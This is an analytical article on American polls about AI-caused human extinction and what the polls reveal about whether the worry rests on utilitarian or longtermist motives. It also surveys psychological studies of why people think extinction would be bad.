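# Public opinion polls on AI extinction risk and what they imply about moral motive

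## The charge that AI extinction worry is utilitarian, and the reply from polls

Since 2023 pollsters, mostly in the United States, have asked people whether artificial intelligence (AI) could end the human race, and large shares have said this possibility worries them. Extinction risk is the chance that every human dies. Existential risk (x-risk) is a wider term that also covers any other permanent loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a dictatorship that never ends. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI.

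Critics trace the worry about AI extinction to a small intellectual circle that draws on utilitarianism and longtermism. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone's equally. Longtermism is the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority now. If the critics are right, people who reject those ideas have some reason to distrust the warnings. Defenders of the worry cite polls and reply that far too many people share it for it to belong to a philosophical school.

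### The critics' charge

The best-known critics are Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics. Torres made the charge at length in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), arguing that longtermists reduce morality to "an abstract numbers game" in which people who do not yet exist outweigh those who do. Torres quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who suppose that 10¹⁴ lives are still to come. Lowering the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth as much as saving a million lives, since 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "existential risk" in 2002, has used a figure of 10⁵⁴ future lives, most of them in computer simulations. With numbers that large, almost any reduction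 in extinction risk outweighs almost any benefit to people alive today.

Torres thinks this arithmetic explains why some wealthy technologists rank AI above climate change. Climate change could kill or displace enormous numbers of people and still leave survivors to rebuild, while a hostile AI might kill everyone. Toby Ord, another longtermist, puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 for climate change and 1 in 10 for AI.

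Two years later, Torres made the same charge against the CAIS statement. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, Torres (2023) traces the "primary impetus" for such statements to what Torres and Gebru call the TESCREAL bundle: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres argues that these movements share the hope that humanity will re-engineer itself, settle space and fill it with trillions of happy digital people. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good, has funded much of the work on existential risk. Torres estimates that at least 90% of CAIS's funding comes from the TESCREAL community, and adds that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to popularise the idea of an AI that turns on its makers. Torres claims that many notable signatories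 hold TESCREAL views, but not that all signatories do.

Most people take "extinction" to mean the permanent end of *Homo sapiens*, which Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls terminal extinction. Final extinction happens only if our species dies out and leaves no successors, and normative extinction happens if it leaves successors that lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. On Torres's view, people inside the bundle ultimately fear only final and normative extinction, and many would welcome a future in which conscious digital minds replaced us. Agreement that we must prevent human extinction may therefore be "merely superficial", because a voter and a campaigner could both say it and want quite different things.

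Other versions of the charge have different targets. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces a 2024 paper by Gebru and Torres on the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most tasks. The paper traces much of that drive's moral framework to Anglo-American eugenics. In *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, Torres (2025) extends the accusation to Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. The philosophical essay *The toxic ideology of longtermism* calls the emphasis on existential dangers "theoretically unjustified and morally damaging", and objects to longtermism generally for drawing attention away from present suffering.

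Brennan points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that an effective altruist can accept the case for worrying about AI and reject transhumanism. Torres often treats people who discuss the same ideas as if they held the same beliefs. Brennan thinks the disagreement is really about facts. People who believe that AI might kill everybody within 30 years will worry about AI, people who don't will worry more about the climate, and "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it." That seems right when the probability is high, since a 1-in-10 chance that everyone dies should alarm people of nearly any moral outlook. At one in a billion, the philosophy matters a great deal, because only astronomical numbers of future people could then justify a large sacrifice, and the passages Torres quotes make claims of that kind.

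Torres, longtermism's most persistent critic, also gives a reason to prevent extinction that does not depend on longtermism. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* separates existential risk in the longtermist sense, the loss of a vast technological future, from the everyday sense of everyone dying. Torres writes that nobody need care about the loss of that future, but "of course" people should care about everyone dying, since the dead would include "you, your family and friends". Torres doubts that this is likely, arguing that no one has given a plausible account of how an AGI would kill everyone. Torres was once less doubtful. Tangermann's *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction* reports on a Washington Post piece in which Torres called on researchers to slow down or even pause because of the danger. The 2025 article still favours measures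 against extinction because it would bring mass suffering and death.

### Counting only the living

Utilitarianism and longtermism are separate commitments, although people on both sides conflate them. Brennan notes that most of the harm from climate change will fall on people not yet born. A person can want to spare them out of duty or fairness without adding up anyone's well-being.

A utilitarian can also leave unborn people out of the sum. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, so it is no loss if other people are never born. Suppose a government can either save 50 million people for certain or remove a 1% chance that all 8 billion people now alive will die. An official who counts only the living would remove the risk, because 1% of 8 billion is 80 million expected deaths, which is more than 50 million. The official's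 reasoning is still utilitarian, because it gives every life counted the same weight and favors the option that saves more lives in expectation.

The same method can also support an argument against caution. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people alive today and asks what would give them the most expected years of life. In the simplest version, they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and about 1,400 with it, because it would defeat ageing. If *p* is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *p* below about 97%. Bostrom's fuller models add the option of waiting while safety research improves the odds, and they often recommend a short delay. The tolerable risk depends heavily on the 1,400-year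 figure, and would fall to about a third if superintelligence added only 20 years. Two people who both want to maximise the benefit to people alive today could therefore disagree completely about whether to be alarmed.

### The reply from polls

Most sources that make this reply make only part of it. In May 2023 80,000 Hours, a careers charity from the effective altruism movement, wrote about a YouGov poll in which 46% of American adults said they were concerned about AI causing human extinction. Its article, *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, calls worry about such risks "natural" and guesses that most people would agree that avoiding extinction should be a top priority. That August the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for regulation, launched with a poll of its own. In *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as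 New Institute Launches*, its director Daniel Colson claims "a broad consensus among Americans", but the consensus he describes is that policymakers should decide what path AI takes. AIPI also says it means to use public feeling to "pressure lawmakers", which is a reason to look closely at how it words its questions.

Neither text mentions utilitarianism. The full argument is a reconstruction, and it runs roughly as follows:

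1. A large share of the public, in some polls close to half or more, worries that AI could end humanity.
2. Few of these people are utilitarians or longtermists.
3. If the worry depended on utilitarianism or longtermism, few people outside those schools would have it.
4. So the worry does not depend on either.

Whether Premise 1 holds depends heavily on the question asked. In June 2026, for example, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of registered voters thought AI likely to cause extinction, while only 6% named AI among their two top issues. Premise 2 is very plausible, but the pollsters did not test it, since they did not ask about moral theory. Some respondents may also reason in a utilitarian way without knowing the word, by thinking that more deaths are worse and that we should therefore prevent the disaster with the most deaths.

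The problem with premise 3 is the word "depended". Someone who has never read Pasteur can still fear germs because of his work. Similarly, philosophers concerned with the far future may have introduced the worry about AI extinction, and the public may have picked up the conclusion from headlines without the philosophy. In that case we would expect many non-utilitarians to be worried, so the polls neither support nor weaken Torres's claim about where the worry came from.

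### Four conclusions, and what a poll can reach

People who cite the polls may have any of four conclusions in mind:

- (a) The worry is not confined to utilitarians.
- (b) Ordinary people's motive for worrying is not utilitarian.
- (c) Good reasons for the worry exist that need no utilitarian premises.
- (d) The campaigners' own motive is not utilitarian.

A poll of worry is direct evidence only about (a), and it is good evidence there. Given the YouGov figure, anyone who rejects the conclusion would have to believe that nearly half of American adults are utilitarians.

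For (b), pollsters would have to ask about reasons. Someone who ticks "very concerned" reports how concerned they are, but the form doesn't ask why.

A poll cannot settle whether good reasons exist (c), which is a matter of argument. The YouGov poll listed nine possible causes of extinction, including alien invasion and an act of God, and 80,000 Hours considers some of the respondents' fears "off base". The relevant evidence for (c) is work such as *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, in which Shulman and Thornley argue that the case for preventing catastrophes does not rest on longtermism and that standard cost-benefit analysis supports it. Torres accepts (c) for extinction in the everyday sense but disputes the odds.

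The campaigners' motive (d) is the one Torres attacks, and it is the furthest from anything a national poll measures. Campaigners are too few to show up in a sample of a thousand adults, and they are unusual in other ways. Learning what moves them requires reading what they write and asking them. A poll can help only a little. If millions of people come to the worry by ordinary routes, a campaigner may have done so too, even one paid by an effective altruist foundation, but the poll cannot show that any campaigner did.

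The gap between (a) and (b) is wide because at least five motives would produce the same answer to a pollster.

- **Fear for oneself and one's family.** Extinction matters to this person because it includes them. A disaster that killed only their own town would frighten them as much.
- **Concern for everyone now alive.** Extinction is then the worst possible disaster because it has the most victims. Torres calls this an equivalence view, on which the badness of extinction is nothing over and above the suffering and early deaths it involves. A utilitarian can hold it, and so can someone who is simply moved by other people's deaths.
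- **The belief that nobody may gamble with other people's lives.** The objection is to companies imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it. Bostrom's 1,400 years would not move this person, even at a risk far below 97%.
- **Attachment to humanity and its culture.** Here the loss is the species and what it has made, its languages and its unfinished science included. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, has reportedly dismissed efforts to protect humanity from AI as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024).
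- **Concern for future generations.** Longtermists have made this their own cause, but plenty of grandparents feel it without a theory.

Pollsters could distinguish the motives of some of these people by asking how bad it would be if everyone on Earth freely decided to have no children and the last generation died old and content. Someone attached to humanity would object to this far more than someone who feared only for the living, who would find little wrong with it. The answers still wouldn't identify the utilitarians, because utilitarians disagree about such an ending. Torres recounts that Jan Narveson, a person-affecting utilitarian, saw nothing bad in it, while Henry Sidgwick, who also counted possible future people, thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

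## What the polls asked and what they found

The 46% that 80,000 Hours wrote about refers to two results from polls that the polling company YouGov ran about a week apart. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". 19% were very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned, 23% not very concerned and 17% not concerned at all, while 13% were not sure. YouGov published both polls in its own name. It sells research to businesses, so a striking result brings it publicity, but a reputation for slanted questions would drive customers away.

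### The same answer twice

The first poll drew criticism, partly because respondents had just read a warning about AI when they reached the third question, the one at issue. YouGov had first asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and then whether people supported a six-month pause in some AI development, quoting an open letter's fear of "profound risks to society and humanity".

YouGov ran another poll on 7–11 April, of 1,000 adult citizens. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the question about a pause to after those on extinction. The poll began by asking how likely the human race was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 or a million years, and how concerned people were about that, whatever the cause. It also listed AI alongside eight other possible causes. Respondents could now call extinction by AI impossible, as 10% did, and only the others were asked how concerned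 they were about it. The result hardly changed, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned.

So the open letter's wording probably did not produce the 46%. Earlier questions still might have, since the second poll asked people several questions about the end of humanity before AI came up.

AI came fifth of the nine causes, at 46%. Two-thirds of respondents (66%) were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and as many about world war, followed by a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). Below AI came an act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a global inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%). The alien result gives some idea of how readily people say they are concerned. One respondent in ten was concerned about all nine causes, which looks more like general gloom, or a habit of agreeing, than nine separate judgements. But since 46% were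 concerned about AI and only 25% about aliens, at least 21%, or about one adult in five, were concerned about AI but not about aliens.

When YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, before naming any cause, only 43% were concerned. Concern about AI ending the human race was three points higher, and concern about nuclear weapons doing so was 23 points higher. This is also puzzling, because anyone concerned about a particular cause of human extinction should be concerned about extinction in general. The gap for AI could be chance, since the margin of error was about 3%. The gap for nuclear weapons implies that at least 23% of respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race but not about its end in general.

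YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to rate a detailed story as more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. A named cause gives people something to picture. They may also take the question to be "do nuclear weapons worry me?" rather than "does human extinction worry me?" If so, some of the 46% feel uneasy about AI but have given little thought to extinction.

### Easier and harder questions in 2023

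Three months later, the AI Policy Institute published a much higher figure. It commissioned YouGov to survey 1,001 voters on 18–21 July 2023, and reported that 76% believed AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race. Someone who sees a 1% chance of extinction in the next five centuries could honestly agree with that and still have told YouGov in April that they were not very concerned. The institute set out to "gauge and shape public opinion", and a question this easy to agree with suits the aim of shaping it.

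Rethink Priorities, a think tank and research consultancy, also has ties that might concern a sceptic, since it posted its polls on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of the movement that Torres accuses of spreading the worry. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, state that no candidate or party committee funds the organisation, but this does not rule out other sources of influence. Even so, its figures were among the least alarming of the year.

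In April 2023 Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 American adults online and adjusted the answers to match the population. It thought YouGov's word "concerned" was ambiguous, because it could mean that people thought extinction was probable, thought it would be terrible, or often worried about it. So it asked separately how worried people were and how likely they thought extinction was within set periods. It found that 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50. In YouGov's second poll, which set no time limit for AI, 44% had called extinction from AI at least somewhat likely. When Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

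Seventy-two percent of respondents said that in daily life they worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects. The question covered any harm to their own lives or to society, including job losses, though the figure is often cited in discussions of extinction. People who expected AI to do more harm than good were especially likely to worry, and that expectation predicted worry better than belief in extinction did.

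Rethink Priorities (2023) polled Americans again on 2–3 June, days after the CAIS statement came out. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% agreed with the statement and that many of those who disagreed thought other threats were more imminent. Respondents also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean estimate was 26% and the median 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%.

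Those three numbers can all describe the same group of people. Suppose ten people answer 1, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 80%. The most common answer is 1%, the median is 15%, and the mean is just under 26% because three people gave very high numbers. Opinion is spread out, with a cluster near zero and a long tail of higher answers, so a mean of 26% doesn't show that the typical American sees a one-in-four chance of extinction. Some of the people in the tail may have said 50% because they had no idea. The people near zero may still be concerned, since a 1% chance that everybody dies is a large risk.

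In 2023, the Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. This figure is often cited alongside the polls on extinction risk, but it isn't comparable, because someone worried only about privacy would count towards it.

### Three years of the same question

YouGov's results are the best guide to the trend because it has kept its question almost unchanged. In November 2023, 43% of 1,989 adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction (YouGov, 2023). The share fell to 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults in late November and early December 2024, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* YouGov (2025) found 37% in March and 43% in June.

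Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens the question and found that 45% were worried, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. After three years of rapid progress in AI, worry about extinction had returned to its starting level. The question was the last of the 30 that YouGov published from that survey, after items on surveillance, harmful weapons and whether to trust AI with decisions about deadly force. If this order affected the answers, it probably raised concern.

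Much of this worry may not be specific to AI. In another 2026 survey, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, only four points lower than when the question was about AI.

Although the total had stayed steady, a political divide had emerged by September 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts concern at 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives, compared with 42% and 45% in 2023. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey of 18–21 September, reports a similar split on a broader question, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

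By contrast, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) calls partisan differences "negligible". Its questions were mostly about policy, such as whether companies should build the most powerful systems only if people can shut them down, and a conservative who thinks extinction is far-fetched can still support that requirement.

### From 27% to 73% in four months

Polls taken in 2026 found that between about a quarter and about three-quarters of the public was worried. Jain reported the lowest figure, from a survey by the magazine The Argument. The highest comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the university produced with its schools of computing and business. A poll that Public First conducted for Politico, described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), falls in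 between.

| Date in 2026 | Pollster | View that respondents expressed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March–2 April | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| 29 May–3 June | The Argument | Likely that AI will drive humanity extinct | 27% |
| 13–15 September | Public First for Politico | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
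| Published 30 September | Quinnipiac | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

None of these sponsors campaigns on AI, but news organisations gain from dramatic headlines and can create one by choosing which answers to add together. Politico's 63% combines the 17% who thought the destruction of humanity "almost certain", the 20% who called the risk significant and the 26% who called it moderate. Without the last group, the figure would be 37%.

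Between the second poll and the third, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for slower development of advanced AI. Common Dreams reported a call for a pause that cited whistleblowers' warnings, and Quinnipiac's release mentions recent warnings about rogue AI agents. Some of the rise therefore probably reflects a real change in opinion.

YouGov asked the same question before and after, which helps to separate the effect of events from that of wording. If moderates fell somewhere between liberals and conservatives that September, the overall share on YouGov's question was between 44% and 61%, at least 12 points below Quinnipiac's figure from the same month. Part of that gap comes from people who had no view. In YouGov's spring survey, 18% chose "not sure", whereas only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Excluding those who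 were unsure raises YouGov's 45% to 54%. The rest of the gap may be due to wording, since it is easier to believe that AI could potentially threaten survival than that it will end the human race.

The wording also leaves open what people imagine happening. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Some of the 73% may be thinking of a terrorist with an AI-designed virus rather than the hostile superintelligence in Bostrom's book. Still, most Americans worry that AI models will harm people on their own, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

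Answers to questions about the pace of development depend just as much on the options offered. When Public First offered a choice between pausing and continuing, 48% chose to pause and 31% chose to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would probably accept a milder measure.

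Most respondents favour caution, however the question is worded. In October, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of adults in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC thought AI was developing too fast, and 8% too slowly. *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that Quinnipiac's respondents put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation by 81% to 14%.

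### Did the public catch the worry from campaigners?

The early figures do not fit well with the idea that campaigners planted the worry. If they had, it should have been rare before they began and grown as they became louder. In Monmouth University polls, 44% of Americans were worried about AI as a threat to human existence in 2015, and 55% were in January 2023, two months before the open letter calling for a pause and four months before the CAIS statement. In the year and a half after that statement, worry on YouGov's question fell by about ten points.

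Monmouth's figures need some caution because, as Rethink Priorities points out, the 2023 poll described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may bring hostile machines to mind. The 2015 result shows that the campaigns of 2023 did not create the worry, but Bostrom and his readers could still have contributed to it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and Musk and Stephen Hawking had both issued public warnings before the 2015 poll. Films about murderous machines had also been around for decades.

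The partisan shift suggests otherwise. Conservatives and liberals were about equally worried in 2023. Since then, liberals have become much more worried and conservatives have not. Over the same period, Donald Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk and opposed a slowdown, while the heads of leading AI companies have asked for one. The most likely explanation is that many people take their view of the danger from public figures they trust, or react against those they don't. Dislike of Trump or of the AI companies might also explain part of the shift. It is very unlikely that the shift happened because a fifth of liberals adopted utilitarianism.

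People with more exposure to AI worry more about extinction. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, the figure was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 13 points higher than among the general public. Their concern may come from the technology itself or from arguments about it. Age complicates the comparison, because 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those over 65, and younger people may use AI more.

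The public probably got some of its worry from other people, but the evidence suggests that it adopted a belief about the facts. About half of Public First's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction sincerely believe their warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. People can believe such a warning without knowing about longtermism. But if millions of people are worried because a few experts are, their numbers add little to the case that the danger is real.

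## What reasons people have for wanting to prevent extinction

Pollsters have asked people how worried they are about extinction, and psychologists have tried to find out why people think it would be bad. The best-known experiment on this question uses a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit published decades before the first public polls about AI.

### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater.

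With today's 8 billion people, going from peace to a near-extinction that kills 99% of them means 7.92 billion deaths, and going from there to extinction adds another 80 million. Someone who counts deaths will find the first step far worse, but someone who counts lost future lives will find the second far worse, because the survivors of near-extinction could rebuild and have descendants. Bostrom conservatively estimated 10¹⁶ future lives, more than a million times the number of people alive today, and only extinction would prevent all of them. Parfit thought the second step was "very much greater" and predicted that most people would disagree.

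People can agree with Parfit without being utilitarians. He expected support from "two very different groups". Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. The other group sees little value in a sum of happiness and cares about science, art and progress towards a just world, and the highest achievements in these would come in future centuries. A utilitarian could also disagree with Parfit, because one with a person-affecting view would count only the deaths. His comparison is therefore a good test of whether people care most about humanity's long future, but not of whether they are utilitarians.

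### What most people answer, and what changes their minds

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's prediction by surveying about 2,500 people from the British public, the American public and the student body at Oxford. In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad. Participants also rated how strongly they felt that humanity needed to prevent it, and the average was 6 out of 7.

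For the main experiment, the researchers replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations, and did not say what caused the catastrophe. They also lowered the death toll in the middle outcome from 99% to 80%, to make recovery more believable. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and most put no catastrophe first and extinction last. The researchers asked those participants which difference was greater, the one between nobody dying and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100%. They classed people who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

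The researchers randomly assigned some members of the public to altered versions of the question. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras. In another, it left people unable to have children but killed nobody. In a third, the researchers reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences and pointed out that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people but not from losing everyone. In the last, they told participants that humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness unless it went extinct. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected. Its last column covers people devoted to reducing existential risk.

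| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | Existential-risk campaigners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic comparison | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Excellent future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right that most people see a greater difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction than between near-extinction and extinction. Schubert and his co-authors think that people feel strongly for the victims and so focus on the immediate deaths, which are nearly as numerous in near-extinction as in extinction. That would explain why more people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, for whom they probably feel less strongly. The zebra result also suggests that people can value a species for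 its own sake, since presumably few of them were thinking about the total happiness of future zebras.

The sterility version fits the explanation less well. The rise among Americans was small enough to be chance, and more than half of respondents in both countries still thought the step from no one being sterile to 80% being sterile was worse, even though no one died. They may have been thinking of the billions of living people who would never have children, which is also a concern for the present generation.

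Most people want to prevent extinction, but their main unprompted reason is that people would die, rather than the longtermist's reason, that future generations would never exist. If the same holds for extinction caused by AI, most of those who tell YouGov they are concerned about it are thinking mainly of the people who would die.

However, their answers changed easily. In both countries, the reminder about long-term consequences doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Many participants may not have thought about the future until someone mentioned it. The researchers favour this explanation, partly because people who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But participants may also have been able to tell from the reminder which answer was expected. In a blog post with the same title as the paper,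 Schubert calls lay views on the question "relatively unstable".

The 77% in the last row can't be read as the share of participants who are utilitarians, because that version also told them that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which would matter to Parfit's lovers of art and science whatever they thought about happiness. Still, many ordinary people give the longtermist's reason a lot of weight once they think about it, though most give it little before then.

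The campaigners answered the basic comparison very differently, finding extinction uniquely bad without any reminder. This is some evidence for Torres's view of what moves them. But the 86% comes from only 28 people, and the researchers recruited them through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, where longtermists were likely to be common. The result is not evidence about people who began campaigning later or outside that movement.

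### Reasons people accept from a list

Concern for the future looks stronger when researchers show people a list of reasons. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys in the United States and one in China. Between 66% and 70% of participants said extinction within the next century would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were that extinction would destroy all human progress, break our duty to protect future generations, and cause pain to those who died. On average, they thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but they still tended to think a painless one would be bad.

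Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023), in *The Longtermism Beliefs Scale*, asked 402 Americans to rate seven similar reasons from 1 to 7, with these average scores:

| Why extinction would be bad | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| It would cause pain and harm to those who died | 5.59 |
| We would have failed in our duty to future generations | 5.57 |
| All human progress would be lost | 5.56 |
| Future people would not have good lives | 5.39 |
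| We would have failed in our duty to past generations | 5.35 |
| We would lose the chance of an ideal society | 4.66 |
| My own life would no longer have meaning | 4.05 |

The utilitarian longtermist's reason, that future people would miss out on good lives, ranked fourth, but only 0.2 points behind the top reason. Participants could agree with every reason, and many evidently agreed with most of them. This result is compatible with the 2019 experiment because a list shows which reasons people accept, while Parfit's comparison requires them to decide which of two conflicting reasons matters more.

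Several of the popular reasons are hard to fit into a utilitarian calculation. For example, people felt a duty to the dead almost as strongly as they regretted the loss of future lives, though the dead gain nothing if we preserve what they made. The list of reasons did not include fear for oneself or one's family, so we cannot learn from the results how common that motive is.

### Self-interest

A study of AI's effects in general gives some evidence about people's motives. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. According to Travis M.'s *Study Report*, 43% were more concerned for society than for themselves, 2.4% were more concerned for themselves, and 54% were equally concerned.

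Many people report more concern for society than for themselves, which would be odd if they cared only about themselves. Part of the gap may come from optimism, because people often expect misfortune to happen to somebody else. But a purely selfish person who expected AI to ruin only other people's lives would have little reason to be concerned.

Selfish and unselfish worry are harder to tell apart for extinction than for job losses. Someone can keep their job while AI puts their neighbours out of work, whereas extinction would kill the respondent along with everyone else. The Clearer Thinking result makes it unlikely that selfishness explains most worry about AI, but it doesn't show how much of the worry about extinction is fear for oneself.

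Participants also rated 16 specific concerns. Misinformation ranked first, and the possibility that AI systems might suffer ranked last by a clear margin. That rating is probably low because most participants doubt that a machine can suffer. It could also mean that few of them are utilitarians, since a utilitarian who thought AI could suffer would have to count that suffering.

### Reasons in people's own words

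Open questions avoid putting reasons into people's heads. In June 2025 the survey behind Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) asked 5,023 American adults to rate AI's risks to society. The 57% who rated them high then explained why. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) sorts their main reasons into themes:

- 27% said AI would erode human abilities and connections.
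- 18% said it would make accurate information harder to find or recognise.
- 17% doubted that people could control it.
- 11% feared that criminals and others would misuse it.

Of these reasons, control comes closest to the fear of extinction, and 17% of the 57% gave it, or about one adult in ten. Even that overstates how many had extinction in mind, because the man Pew quotes on this theme worried that regulators would be too slow to deal with the upheaval. In the same month, 43% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Evidently, many of them are concerned about extinction when a pollster raises it but would not give it as their main objection to AI.

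The most common answers were about what AI might do to people's character. One woman wrote that meeting and overcoming hardship is "essential to forming our character", and a teacher wanted children to develop curiosity and creativity with "our own human brains". A utilitarian could share these worries on the grounds that lazy or lonely people are less happy. But the respondents seem to value human abilities for their own sake, which puts them closer to Parfit's second group than to his first.

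In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans for their views on the CAIS statement and sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed with it by the reasons they gave. Of these, 36% said other priorities mattered more, 23% denied that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. Smaller groups thought that humans would always control AI (9%) or pointed to its benefits (9%). A comment could count under more than one reason.

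None of the themes was that extinction would be acceptable. A few of the 342 may well have thought so, since 7% to 9% of people call extinction good when researchers ask directly, but it was not a common reason for rejecting the statement. Most of the disagreement was about how likely or how close the danger was. The answers about other priorities are more ambiguous, because someone who puts climate change ahead of AI may think AI is less dangerous, or may care more about people who are already suffering than about a catastrophe that might never come.

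Rethink Priorities warns that such explanations may be "post hoc rationalizations", reasons people construct after reaching a view in some other way. This applies equally to Pew's answers and to ratings of a list. It is less of a problem for the experiment with Parfit's comparison, because the researchers did not ask participants to explain themselves, but altered one version of the question at a time and observed how the answers changed. Rethink Priorities did not sort the comments of people who agreed with the statement, many of whom only repeated that AI was risky.

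### Do people with longtermist views worry more about AI?

If worry about AI came from longtermism, people with longtermist views should worry more than others. Syropoulos and his co-authors tested this with a questionnaire on concern for the long-term future. They reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

In the first study, of 397 Americans, longtermist beliefs correlated only weakly with concern about uncontrolled AI (0.14), accounting for about 2% of the differences in concern between people. In the next study, participants ranked six threats to humanity, and those with stronger longtermist beliefs ranked AI lower (a correlation of −0.20). This may not mean they were less worried about AI, because they also ranked climate change higher, which must push at least one other threat down. In a third study, 903 people rated each threat separately, and the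 results showed no link between longtermist beliefs and concern about AI.

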